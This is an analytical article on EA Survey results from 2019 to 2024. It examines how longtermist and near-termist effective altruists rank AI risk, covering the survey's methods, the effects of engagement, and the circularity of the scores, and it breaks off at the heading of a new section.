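# How longtermist and near-termist effective altruists rank AI risk: the EA Survey, 2019–2024

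## What does the EA Survey ask, and how can it tell a longtermist from a near-termist?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch the movement, says it has tens of thousands of followers. Its members often argue about causes, which are problems people can direct money and work toward. Causes include global health and poverty, animal welfare, and a group concerned with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. AI risk, the survey's label for reducing risks from artificial intelligence, usually belongs to that group.

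Much of the argument is between longtermists and near-termists. Longtermists think that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, or among the most important. Near-termists (some sources write "neartermists") favour causes that help people or animals alive now or soon. One would expect longtermists to rank AI risk near the top and near-termists to rank global health and poverty there.

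The EA Survey, an online questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, is the main source of numbers on how longtermists and near-termists rank AI risk. Its published reports do not group respondents by a self-chosen label, so anyone comparing longtermists with near-termists has to infer the two groups from other answers. Over the years the analysts have offered five ways of doing this, which pick out different sets of people.

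### Who runs the survey and who answers it

The first survey took place in 2014 as a project of the nonprofit Rethink Charity, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In Rethink Charity's report on causes in the 2019 survey, Neil Dullaghan still described the survey as a Rethink Charity project, with analysis by researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018. By the 2020 edition, the survey was Rethink Priorities' own project. There was no survey in 2016, and since 2020 the full questionnaire has come out every second year.

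| Wave | Who answered | What it offers for splitting respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,513 self-identified effective altruists, of whom 2,033 rated at least one cause | Forced choice between broad areas |
| 2020 | At least 1,621 people (the number who answered the question on gender) | Factor analysis of the ratings; a statement of longtermism |
| November–December 2022 | 2,964 to 3,143 ratings for each cause | Longtermist and near-termist scores; highest-rated cause; a new longtermism statement |
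| Supplement, December 2023–January 2024 | About 600 people, fewer on some questions | No split; respondents shared out resources among causes |
| 2024, launched on 9 December | 2,078 people, of whom about 1,850 rated causes | Division of resources among four categories; the longtermism statement again |

The survey's results come out slowly. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, which Jamie Elsey and David Moss published in May 2024, covers both the 2022 wave and the supplement. The corresponding report on the 2024 wave appeared in December 2025, a year after that survey launched.

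That wave appears to be the latest. The list of forum posts by Moss, who leads the surveys department at Rethink Priorities, runs to late January 2026 and includes none about a newer one. In February 2026, Ballan summarised the 2024 results for the organisation's digest in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, describing them as recently released. A reader asked underneath why there had been no 2025 survey. Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, list surveys of the EA community among the department's specialities but name no new edition. The survey depends on outside money. For Rethink Priorities' *2024 version of the EA Survey*, a grant-making fund within the movement had covered half the cost, and the team appealed publicly for the rest.

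The survey recruits by open invitation. For the 2022 wave, the team posted a link on the EA Forum in *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022) and also recruited through the movement's newsletter, local group organisers, and the social media accounts of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the community. Respondents could pass on a separate sharing link, which let the team see where answers came from. The newsletter invited anyone who thought of themselves as an effective altruist "however loosely", including newcomers. Sleegers and Moss (2024) made an equally broad invitation in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*. They said the main section would take about ten minutes and offered a prize draw whose winner gives $1,000 to charity.

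None of this produces a random sample, and Moss doubts that one is possible. In the discussion under *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, he pointed out that nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, so the team has no known population against which to weight the answers. The team could draw names at random from the newsletter's subscribers or the forum's users, but neither group is likely to resemble the rest of the movement. Screening the general public would find far too few people. In an American survey of about 6,000 people, around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and Moss estimated that between one and three had any real engagement with it. The team can still test particular worries, for instance by dropping everyone whom a given organisation referred to the survey and checking whether a result still holds.

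The EA Survey may underrepresent people who reject longtermism. Moss thinks it reaches a larger share of highly engaged EAs than of everyone else, and the highly engaged lean longtermist. Respondents rate their own involvement in EA on five levels, and the analysts count the top two ("considerable" and "high") as high engagement and the rest as low. In 2022, about 55% of respondents fell into the high group.

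### The rating scale

The core question about causes has kept nearly the same form since 2015. Respondents indicate roughly how much priority effective altruists should give each cause on a list, using five levels:

- 1: no resources at all should go to this cause
- 2: it is not a priority, though it should get some resources
- 3: it deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities
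- 4: it should be a near-top priority
- 5: it should be the top priority

The 2019 version added a "not considered / not sure" option, which the analysts left out of their calculations.

This format doesn't force respondents to rank causes. The 2019 questionnaire included a request beside the top option to choose only one cause, but respondents could ignore it, and 278 of the 1,687 who named a top priority named more than one. Respondents can therefore give both AI risk and global health and poverty a 5, and many do, which makes it harder to sort them into two camps.

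The list of causes has also changed. It has included AI risk, global health and poverty, and animal welfare since 2015, but biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks became separate items only in 2018. Respondents may also misread a label that hasn't changed. The day after the 2024 survey launched, one reader complained that "mental health" could mean either a global health problem or therapy for effective altruists. Sleegers and Moss meant the global problem, and they added a clarification while the survey was open. This ambiguity matters because mental health makes up half of the near-termist score in the 2022 analysis.

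### Five substitutes for a label

In a comment on the 2020 report on causes, a reader asked for a figure it lacked, the number of people who identify with longtermism, "shorttermism", or neither. Moss offered two substitutes. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents had agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism. In 2019, 40.8% had picked the long-term future when they had to choose one broad area. The two questions measure different things, and the movement can hardly have changed that much in a year.

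The 2019 forced-choice question offered five options: global health and poverty, animal welfare, meta, the long-term future (which the questionnaire joined with catastrophic and existential risk reduction), and other. "Meta" means work on effective altruism itself, such as building the movement or studying which causes deserve priority. The forced choice rules out ties, but people who chose something other than the long-term future are not all near-termists. According to Rethink Charity's report, among people who had given top priority to cause prioritisation, 36% chose meta and 35% chose the long-term future, so a fair number of longtermists probably chose meta. Moss said he was not a big fan of the question, partly because the answers matched poorly with the ratings of individual causes.

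A second approach ignores what people call themselves and looks for causes that the same people rate alike. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* did this with exploratory factor analysis. The method starts with the correlation between the ratings of every pair of causes, which shows, for example, whether respondents who rate biosecurity highly also tend to rate nuclear security highly. It then assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, underlie the ratings. Each cause has a loading on each factor, a number that measures how closely its ratings follow that factor. If two causes share one factor and have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 (invented figures), the model predicts a correlation between them of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

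Several versions of the model gave the same three factors, which the analysts named longtermist, meta and near-termist. Animal welfare and "broad longtermism", an item for long-term causes other than existential risks, were each only weakly associated with their factor. Factor analysis can show that people who rate AI risk highly also tend to rate biosecurity highly, but not why. The factor names are the analysts' interpretation, and readers have disputed whether they fit.

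The analysts built scores from these clusters. In the version Elsey and Moss used for 2022, the longtermist score is a respondent's average rating of AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. The near-termist score is the average rating of mental health and of global health and poverty. Subtracting the near-termist score from the longtermist score indicates which way the respondent leans.

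A hypothetical respondent rates AI risk 5, biosecurity 4, nuclear security 3 and other existential risks 4, so their longtermist score is (5 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 4. They rate global health and poverty 4 and mental health 2, so their near-termist score is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. The difference is +1, which means they lean towards the longtermist causes.

The invented respondent's +1 is weaker evidence of a longtermist lean than it seems, because they rate global health and poverty exactly as highly as the average longtermist cause. The whole difference comes from their low rating for mental health. AI risk also makes up a quarter of the longtermist score, so using that score to test whether longtermists rate AI risk highly partly compares AI risk with itself. Without AI risk, the respondent's lean shrinks to about +0.67.

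The score also has no cut-off, and Elsey and Moss remark that a continuous scale doesn't straightforwardly show who counts as a longtermist overall. For 2022 they added a third method that does. It classifies respondents by which kind of cause received their highest rating, whatever that rating was, so someone who gave nothing above a 4 is classified by their 4s. The invented respondent gave their only 5 to AI risk, so they count as longtermist only. If they had also given global health and poverty a 5, they would count as both longtermist and near-termist, as 26% of the real respondents did.

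This count uses a wider list of causes than the scores do:

| Cause | Highest-rated-cause method | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security, other existential risks | Longtermist | Longtermist |
| Other longtermist causes | Longtermist | Left out |
| Global health and poverty, mental health | Near-termist | Near-termist |
| Other near-termist causes | Near-termist | Left out |
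| Animal welfare | Neither | Left out |
| Climate change | Neither | Left out |
| Cause prioritisation, EA movement building | Neither | Separate meta score |

Whether to count climate change as a near-termist cause is a judgement call. Its ratings clearly correlate with those of the near-termist causes, but some people think of it as a problem for future generations, and in 2019, 46% of those who gave it top priority chose the long-term future in the forced choice. Leaving out animal welfare matters more. A respondent who gives a 5 only to animal welfare falls in neither camp, even if they are thinking entirely of hens alive today and are a near-termist in the ordinary sense.

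The longtermism statement is the survey's most direct measure of belief. Since 2022, respondents have rated on a five-point scale how much they agree that what matters most in doing good is how our actions affect the very long-term future. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed, with answers clustered at mild agreement and mild disagreement. Someone who thinks the far future is one of the most important considerations, but not the single most important, is a longtermist by the usual definition and could still disagree with the statement. Agreement was far higher in 2020, but that survey used a different item, so the two figures do not show a decline in longtermism.

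The fifth method, introduced in the 2024 wave, asked respondents what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each of four categories: longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), near-term causes focused on humans, near-term causes focused on animals, and everything else. The four averages that Ballan reports add up to about 106% because the analysts averaged each category over only the respondents who filled it in. Unlike the forced choice, this question shows how far respondents lean towards longtermist or near-term causes, and it includes animal welfare on the near-term side. But it has no separate category for AI risk. The 2023–24 supplement had one, alongside global health and development, farmed animal welfare, wild animal welfare, other existential risks and "other".

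Julie Pedersen and David Moss, who analysed the 2024 wave, did not rebuild the longtermist and near-termist scores. They caution against treating the new categories as direct replacements, because the two sets contain causes that don't match one for one. The invented respondent's +1 has no equivalent in 2024, and subtracting one year's figure from the other's cannot show whether longtermism gained support. Responses to the longtermism statement can be compared between 2022 and 2024. For the longer period from 2019, the comparable data are all respondents' ratings of each cause.

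## How did AI risk's rank among all respondents change between 2019 and 2024?

By average rating, AI risk rose from third place in 2019 to a tie for first with global health and poverty in 2024. Global health and poverty had ranked first alone in 2019 and 2020.

| Wave | Place of AI risk by average rating | Nearby causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Third | Behind global health and poverty and cause prioritisation; ahead of climate change and biosecurity |
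| 2020 | Joint second | Level with cause prioritisation; behind global health and poverty |
| 2022 | Roughly joint first | Level with global health and poverty and with biosecurity |
| 2024 | Joint first | Level with global health and poverty; biosecurity and animal welfare next |

### From third place to a tie

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* also put AI risk third by number of "top priority" answers, but with climate change second, behind global health and poverty. In its *EA Survey 2018*, AI risk had been second and climate change third. The gap between them in 2019 was small, so the swap may mean little. When AI risk was merged with biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, the combined category came second, much closer to global health and poverty.

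For 2020, the analysts compared average ratings using a model that accounts for each person rating many causes, since some people rate everything highly. Global health and poverty was still clearly ahead. AI risk and cause prioritisation followed with almost identical averages, and biosecurity, climate change, movement building and other existential risks formed the next group.

By 2022, respondents rated global health and poverty, AI risk and biosecurity clearly above the other causes. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* compares these three by "probability of superiority", which uses only the order of each person's ratings and so doesn't assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. For each respondent, a pair of causes scores 1 if the first is rated higher, 0.5 if the two are rated equally and 0 if the first is rated lower. The probability of superiority is the average of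 these scores. If four people out of ten rate AI risk above biosecurity, three rate them equally and three rate AI risk lower, the result is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.55, a slight edge for AI risk.

Every comparison among the three leading causes was near 0.5, or about an even split. The figure for biosecurity against climate change was about 0.67, which corresponds to two people favouring biosecurity for every one favouring climate change. For global health and poverty against mental health, it was about 0.75, or three to one in favour of global health and poverty.

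A value of 0.5 could mean that respondents were indifferent, or that half of them put AI risk far above global health and poverty and the other half did the opposite. The 2022 figures for more and less engaged respondents suggest a split like this.

In the 2023–24 supplement, global health and poverty again ranked ahead of AI risk. On average, respondents allocated 29.7% of the movement's resources to global health and poverty and 23.2% to AI risk. Roughly half gave global health and poverty the largest share or tied it for largest, compared with 37% for AI risk. This is weak evidence of a reversal because the survey was smaller and asked a different question, and two causes can deserve the same priority but need different amounts of money.

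In the 2024 wave, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% called global health and poverty one. About 70% rated each cause top or near-top, and both average ratings fell just short of "near-top priority". For biosecurity, 62% chose top or near-top, as Ballan reports, but only 15% called it a top priority. Animal welfare received more top ratings (21%) than biosecurity, but also more low ratings.

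### How far the percentages compare

The 35% from 2024 isn't directly comparable to the corresponding figure for 2019 because the two have different denominators. The 2019 chart shows each cause's share of all "top priority" answers, while the 2024 figure is the share of people rating the cause who called it a top priority. Suppose 100 people rate AI risk, 20 of them call it a top priority, and the whole group gives 125 "top priority" answers across all causes. The same answers would give AI risk 16% by the 2019 method and 20% by the 2024 method.

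The published wording for 2020 and 2022 also omits the "not considered / not sure" option and the request to choose only one top priority, both of which appeared in 2019. In 2020, the survey dropped improving rationality and decision-making from its list of causes, added broad longtermism, and separated movement building from other meta work.

The combined share of top and near-top ratings is a better basis for comparison because in both years it covers people who rated the cause. In 2019, the five highest-rated causes each scored at least 44% on this measure, and only global health and poverty, at 62%, scored above about 49%. AI risk was therefore between 44% and about 49%. By 2024 it had risen to about 70%, an increase of more than 20 points, which seems too large for changes in the form alone to explain.

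However, global health and poverty also rose on the same measure, from 62% to about 70%, even though the analysts say its average rating has fallen since 2015. A change of label may explain the rise. The older questionnaires said only "Global poverty", and some people in 2019 used the write-in box to name global health as a separate cause. A broader label could attract more support without any change in what people value.

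The published accounts also differ on how ratings of other causes changed. According to Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey*, biosecurity and nuclear security rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, possibly because of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Ballan describes a broad peak around 2020, with nuclear security among the causes that declined afterwards. The analysis of the 2024 wave lists the war in Ukraine among likely contributors to the 2020 peak, although the full-scale invasion began in 2022. The accounts agree that AI risk's average rating has risen steadily and that only AI risk and animal welfare have gained since 2022.

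### Did people change their minds?

Each wave is a fresh sample, so a higher average can come from people changing their minds or from different people answering. The 2019 survey has the most direct evidence on whether people changed their minds. It asked whether respondents had favoured a different cause when they first became involved in effective altruism, and 42% of the 1,944 who answered said yes.

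Of the 784 who named their original cause, 57% had started with global health and poverty and 11% with climate change. Close to a quarter of everyone who answered the question had therefore switched from global health and poverty. Respondents mostly switched away from that cause rather than toward it. In the forced choice between broad areas, 84% of those who picked global health and poverty had never switched, while 55% of those who picked the long-term future had switched.

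Fewer of the people who switched causes moved to AI risk. The survey didn't ask people to name their current cause, so the analysts compared each person's old cause with the only cause they now rated as a top priority. Dullaghan's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that AI risk was the most common new cause among people who had left global health and poverty or animal welfare, but well under half of them moved to it, and the rest were spread across many causes.

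These answers depend on memory and on how people interpret their own past. Michelle Hutchinson said on the forum in 2020 that she had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but for years didn't know how to act on it, so she might look like a recent convert from outside. Denise Melchin said she was fairly agnostic about longtermism but had put the community's preferences ahead of her own. A survey could count either of them as having been persuaded.

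### Did different people answer?

Highly engaged respondents, who rate AI risk higher than others do, grew from 44% of the sample in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. This must have raised AI risk's average rating, but not by much. Even if highly engaged respondents rated it a full point higher on the five-point scale, an 11-percentage-point increase in their share would raise the overall average by only 0.11 points.

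Moss wrote in the comments under *EA Survey* that ratings of AI risk rose among both high- and low-engagement respondents between 2019 and 2022. The changing mix of the two groups therefore can't fully explain the overall rise.

Changes in the share of highly engaged respondents probably explain even less of the rise after 2022. In the 2024 wave, 28.7% of all respondents said their main approach to doing good was working full time on an impactful cause, including 42.4% of the highly engaged and 11.7% of the rest. These figures imply that about 55% of the sample was highly engaged, the same as in 2022, yet AI risk's average still rose.

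Near-termists may also have left the movement, which is harder to rule out. If people who cared most about global health stopped calling themselves effective altruists, AI risk's rank would rise in both engagement groups without anyone changing their mind. Melchin raised this possibility in a comment on an article by Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (Todd, 2020) argued that the most engaged respondents now broadly shared the priorities of people who attended the movement's Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting. Michael Plant replied that this agreement was not good news if it came about because dissenters had left. He had the impression that more people had left than had been converted. Jonas Vollmer knew many more people who had been converted than who had left, but wasn't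 sure that this was true of the whole community.

Among 2019 EA Survey respondents whose interest in the movement had fallen over the previous year, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason. In 2024, people who rated AI risk highly were more satisfied with the community, while those who gave global health and poverty the top rating were less satisfied than those who gave it a middle rating. But respondents' estimates of how likely they were to still be involved in three years hardly varied with their rating of either cause. This is mild evidence against a continuing exodus over causes, though it comes only from people who had stayed.

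Many people could have left effective altruism between surveys without the results showing it. The number of respondents fell by well over a third between 2022 and 2024, and the team could not find about three quarters of the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data, though many of them may have skipped the survey or used another email address.

The survey reaching more highly engaged people doesn't fully explain AI risk's rise in the rankings. A good deal of conversion had happened by 2019, but it is unclear how much of the later rise came from conversion and how much from near-termists leaving.

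### Rankings by engagement

Despite the tie for first place in 2022, highly engaged and less engaged respondents ranked the causes quite differently. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk highest on average, and also rated biosecurity above global health and poverty. They rated climate change especially low. Less engaged respondents rated global health and poverty highest, and rated climate change above most of the other causes.

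The same pattern appeared in 2019. Todd found that people who rated their engagement 3 out of 5 most often chose global health and poverty (29.8%) or climate change (19.5%) as their top cause. Among the roughly 450 people at level 5, 48% chose a longtermist cause, 28% a meta cause and 24% a near-term cause.

In 2024, highly engaged respondents again rated AI risk higher than less engaged respondents did, and they also gave higher ratings to animal welfare and movement building. The less engaged gave higher ratings to climate change and to global health and poverty. Greater engagement therefore goes with more concern for animal welfare, not only for existential risk. Ballan calls engagement by far the strongest predictor of priorities, ahead of demographics.

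Grayden, a commenter on the 2022 results, objected that the survey's engagement scale is based mostly on direct work in the movement. Someone with an ordinary job who gives a large part of their salary to global health charities may be just as committed but will count as less engaged. The scale's wording gives this objection some support, since the description of the top level suggests leading a local group or working at an organisation aligned with the movement, and the level below mentions conferences and career coaching. Another commenter added that 80,000 Hours had promoted careers in AI safety and that such jobs increasingly filled its job board. If the jobs that raise someone's engagement rating are in AI, the results will show engaged people favouring AI risk.

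In 2024, less engaged respondents were more than twice as likely as highly engaged ones to say effective giving was their main way of contributing (37.8% against 17.4%).

Moss agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment or impact, but said the pattern also holds for other indicators. His most surprising example was the Giving What We Can pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income. In the 2022 sample, people who had taken it leaned more towards longtermist causes than people who hadn't. The pledge doesn't require a job in the movement, and the organisation behind it had historically focused on global poverty, so this is a good answer to the claim that the result comes purely from counting AI jobs.

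Moss's example is limited because he compared longtermist causes as a group with near-termist ones, rather than looking at AI risk specifically. In 2019, people who got involved through Giving What We Can were also about 10 percentage points more likely to pick global health and poverty in the forced choice, after the analysts adjusted for other characteristics. Todd acknowledged a version of the problem in his own analysis: if people who aren't longtermists find it hard to get jobs in the movement or attend its conferences, it is no surprise that those who do are longtermists.

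### A survey that found the opposite

In 2024, before that year's EA Survey opened, the company AE Studio surveyed about 250 people active in effective altruism and got a very different ranking. Respondents thought the most promising areas were global health and development, animal welfare, and cause prioritisation with effective giving. AI risk and existential risk ranked lower but still averaged 3.84 on a five-point scale. Respondents had expected the community's average to be 4.43.

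AE Studio recruited through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. To count as active, a person had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Nearly everyone in the sample was therefore heavily involved, so the result is some evidence against the view that involvement goes with support for work on AI risk.

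Moss thought AE Studio's conclusion was overstated. He looked separately at the 2022 EA Survey responses of more than 500 people employed by organisations in the movement and more than 800 doing direct work. AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest in both groups. Cameron Berg, replying for AE Studio, argued that the samples still differed, as did the questions. AE Studio had asked how promising each area was, while the EA Survey asks how much priority it should get, which may make people think about trade-offs.

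Moss accepted that wording might explain part of the gap. "Promising" can suggest something new with room to grow, and a person might use the word for a small field that they wouldn't want to fund ahead of a large one. He thought this could help animal welfare, but admitted that it hardly fits global health, one of the movement's oldest and largest causes. Berg assumed that EA Survey respondents couldn't give every cause a high priority, but they can.

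Who could take each survey may matter more than the wording. AE Studio's survey of effective altruists explicitly excluded people doing technical research on AI alignment (work to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), whom it surveyed separately. It therefore left out many of the people most likely to put AI risk first, while the EA Survey includes them.

Berg also cited Rethink Priorities' own data on why people were dissatisfied with the community, where complaints about neglect of animals and global health seemed to match his findings. Moss replied that these data came from 38 people, of whom eight had mentioned animals and four global poverty. Berg said he would give more weight to the EA Survey's priority ratings when deciding what to do, because the sample was much larger and the question about resources was more precise. In the survey wave that opened that December,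 AI risk tied for first and animal welfare was in the leading group for the first time.

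## How differently do longtermist and near-termist respondents rank AI risk?

Respondents who put AI risk first mostly lean longtermist. The published reports don't give separate averages for longtermists and near-termists, so it is harder to say how much higher longtermists rate it. Each of the survey's measures allows a partial comparison, but in most of them some of the gap comes from how the analysts defined the groups or worded the options.

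### The forced choice in 2019

Of the 2,024 people who answered the forced-choice question, which let them pick only one cause area, 40.8% picked the long-term future. Rethink Charity found that 85% of those who had called AI risk a top priority did so. Similarly, 87% of those who had called global health and poverty a top priority picked that area.

The 85% is the share of AI risk's strongest supporters who chose the long-term future. The share of longtermists who called AI risk a top priority could be much lower. About 826 people chose the long-term future. If 300 respondents had called AI risk a top priority (an invented number), 85% of them would be 255 people, or 31% of the 826. With 400 respondents, the same 85% would be 340 people, or 41%.

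Many of those 826 people had other priorities. Climate change received more "top priority" answers than AI risk that year, and 46% of its supporters chose the long-term future. So for every 85 AI risk supporters who chose the long-term future, at least 46 climate change supporters did too, though some people may have supported both. Respondents who reported no engagement with effective altruism favoured the long-term future more than mildly or moderately engaged respondents did, yet their average ratings of AI risk were among the lowest.

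Up to 15% of AI risk's strongest supporters chose some other area, but they weren't necessarily near-termists, since some longtermists probably chose meta.

The 85% may also include near-termists, because the option's name included catastrophic and existential risks. Someone who fears that AI will kill people alive today, but thinks little about later generations, would find their concern named only in that option.

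The wording of the long-term future option can't be the whole explanation, because it fits engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as it fits AI. Among people who had called biosecurity a top priority, 55% chose this option, 30 percentage points less than among those who had said the same of AI risk. The share was 60% for nuclear security and 77% for other existential risks.

### The highest ratings in 2022

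The 2022 analysis sorted respondents by which kind of cause received their highest rating. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* gives these results:

| Causes with the respondent's highest rating | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only longtermist | 37.6% | 47% | 26% |
| Only near-termist | 21% | 13% | 31% |
| Both kinds | 26% | } about 40% together | } about 43% together |
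| Neither kind | about 16% | | |

The two camps overlap a great deal. Of all respondents, 46.8% gave a near-termist cause their highest rating, and roughly 55% of that group (26% of the full sample) rated a longtermist cause equally high.

That longtermist cause need not be AI risk. A respondent who gave a 5 to global health and poverty, a 5 to biosecurity and a 2 to AI risk would count as both longtermist and near-termist. The 55% is therefore an upper limit on how many of these respondents rated AI risk as highly as their favourite near-termist cause. The other 45% rated it lower, but the method doesn't show by how much, because it treats a 4 for AI risk and a 5 for global health and poverty the same as a 1 and a 5.

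By definition, nobody in the "only near-termist" group put AI risk first, because AI risk counts as a longtermist cause and anyone who gave it their highest rating was placed in another group. The group sizes are more informative. About 36% of all respondents gave no longtermist cause their highest rating, so at most about 64% ranked AI risk first or tied for first.

Respondents can lean near-termist without having a low opinion of AI risk. In its 2020 analysis, Rethink Priorities found that respondents who weren't men rated near-termist causes higher than men did at every level of engagement. Among more engaged respondents, the two groups rated longtermist causes about equally and gave about the same support to reducing existential risks. Those who weren't men therefore leaned further towards near-termist causes because they rated those causes higher.

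In the 2022 figures, highly engaged respondents who put only a longtermist cause first outnumbered those who put only a near-termist cause first by more than three to one. Among less engaged respondents, the near-termist group had a small lead.

Highly engaged respondents were about 55% of the sample, so these percentages imply that they made up roughly 69% of the "only longtermist" group and 34% of the "only near-termist" group. Comparing the two groups therefore also means comparing a more engaged group with a less engaged one.

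The longtermists' lead also depends on who answers the survey, which probably overrepresents highly engaged people. If only a fifth of the movement were highly engaged (another invented figure) and each engagement group answered as it did in 2022, about 30% would put only a longtermist cause first and 27% only a near-termist one. The lead would shrink from almost 17 percentage points to about 3.

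A commenter on the results, JWS, wondered how the other longtermist causes would look if the analysts separated AI risk from them. JWS suspected that many objections to longtermism are really objections to giving AI priority. Moss defended the grouping in reply but gave no separate figures.

### Dividing up the movement's resources

Ratings show which cause a person puts first, but not how much they would give to the others. The 2023–24 supplement and the 2024 wave both measured this by asking respondents to divide the movement's resources, though the categories differed. The 2024 averages below come from Ballan.

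| Area | Supplement, 2023–24 | 2024 wave |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 23.2% | No separate category |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% | No separate category |
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | No such category | 35.0% |
| Global health, or near-term causes focused on humans | 29.7% | 36.6% |
| Animals | 23.8% (farmed 18.7%, wild 5.1%) | 24.3% |
| Other | 7.3% | 10.0% |

Of the two, only the supplement has a figure for AI risk itself. On average, respondents gave AI risk about three fifths of what they allocated to existential risks. The question didn't use the label "longtermist", so its wording didn't push respondents who prioritized AI risk towards either camp.

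The supplement didn't divide respondents into longtermists and near-termists, but its results limit how many near-termists would give AI risk nothing. Elsey and Moss estimate in *EA Survey* that each cause except wild animal welfare would get something from at least about 90% of respondents. Even if everyone who would give AI risk nothing was among the roughly half of respondents who put global health and poverty first, about four in five of that half would still give it something.

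Engagement also mattered less in the supplement than in the 2022 ratings. Highly engaged respondents gave more to AI risk and farmed animals, and less to global health and poverty, than less engaged respondents did, but both groups ranked the causes in the same order. The highly engaged gave global health and poverty the largest average share, although in 2022 they gave AI risk the highest average rating. The supplement was much smaller than the main survey and took place a year later, so the change in question may not fully explain the difference.

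Engagement made a clearer difference in the 2024 wave. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports that highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes focused on humans, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%.

Highly engaged respondents also gave 26.1% to near-term causes focused on animals, bringing their near-term total to about 56%, more than they gave to longtermist causes. In 2022, by contrast, 47% of the highly engaged put only a longtermist cause first and 13% only a near-termist one. Much of the difference comes from animal welfare, which the 2022 method left out of both camps.

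Animal welfare does not clearly belong with the near-term causes. Moss said in the comments under AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) that animal welfare ratings were about as strongly related to biosecurity ratings as to global poverty ratings.

In the 2024 survey, respondents who rated AI risk highly allocated almost twice as much of the resources to the longtermist category as those who rated it lower, and less to the near-term categories. Moss reported this in *Is AI risk classified as a longtermist cause?* (2025), a reply to a reader who had asked why AI risk should count as longtermist when many people expect the danger within ten years. He didn't specify which rating levels he was comparing.

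Moss took this as evidence that people who rate AI risk highly don't think of it as a near-term cause. But the category's label was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so it covered global catastrophes whatever a respondent's reason for worrying about them. A near-termist who expected AI to kill billions of people within ten years could have given most of the money to this category. The result shows that people who rate AI risk highly also want more spending in the category that contains it, but not that they care more about the far future.

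### How much of the gap is circular?

The longtermist score has the same problem more directly, because AI risk makes up a quarter of it.

Suppose people rated each cause independently, so that their AI-risk rating did not predict their other ratings, and each cause's ratings had a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The longtermist score, which averages four ratings including AI risk, would have a variance of 1/4, and its covariance with the AI-risk rating would also be 1/4. The correlation between the score and the AI-risk rating would therefore be (1/4) / √(1/4) = 0.5.

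The longtermist score minus the near-termist score has a variance of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, so the correlation is (1/4) / √(3/4), or about 0.29. Longtermists would seem to favour AI risk even in a population with no longtermist or near-termist camps.

In the real data, ratings of the existential risks are positively correlated, so the gap is not entirely an artefact. The analysts could remove the overlap by leaving AI risk out of the score and averaging the other three risks. But this would compare people who support work on biosecurity and nuclear security with people who don't, and the supporters may be thinking only of the next few decades.

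The longtermism statement allows a cleaner comparison because it mentions neither AI nor catastrophes. The analysts could group respondents by whether they agree, disagree or fall in between, and report each group's average rating of AI risk. To show how each group ranks AI risk, they would also need to report the group's average ratings of the other causes.

The published reports don't quite show this. For both 2022 and 2024, the analysts charted how strongly agreement with the statement correlates with ratings of each cause. People who agree tend to rate AI risk higher, but a correlation doesn't show either group's average rating. The correlation could be the same whether agreers averaged 4.6 for AI risk and disagreers 3.6, or 3.6 and 2.6. Disagreers might still rank AI risk among their leading causes in the first case, but would want it to have only modest resources in the second.

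A forum user asked for nearly the same information in August 2023, in *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)*. "P(doom)" is the probability someone assigns to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. The user invited data from the EA Survey, but the replies were personal accounts and arguments. One self-described near-termist put the chance of extinction from AI at between 1% and 5% over 30 years and considered that high, but still expected to do more good by other means. Someone with these views could rate AI risk a 3 or a 4 and global health a 5.

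Outsiders can't easily compare the two groups' rankings themselves. In the 2019 series, Dullaghan promised an anonymised public dataset, but that year's questions about causes didn't ask whether people agreed with longtermism. Rethink Priorities' *Please take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020) announced that the team would not release a dataset for that wave, because preparing one took time and people might avoid the survey if they thought others could identify them. The team had also obscured earlier datasets so heavily that outsiders couldn't reproduce many of its analyses.

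Rethink Priorities wrote in *RP Surveys+* (2022), a set of notes on its methods, that the EA Survey data could not be in the public domain. The team considered producing simulated data for later surveys.

AE Studio did publish the anonymised responses to its own survey. Respondents rated causes and said whether longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus. About 25% agreed and 45% disagreed, so anyone can compare how the two groups rated AI risk. But this comparison is circular too, since many respondents would take "longtermist causes" to include AI risk. Moss also pointed out that people can personally favour longtermist causes without wanting the movement to have a primary focus.

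The easiest way to get particular results from the EA Survey is to ask the team. Sleegers and Moss encouraged decision-makers in the movement to request results from the 2024 wave, and said they could often produce a custom analysis within a day.

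## Does the gap come from beliefs about the far future?

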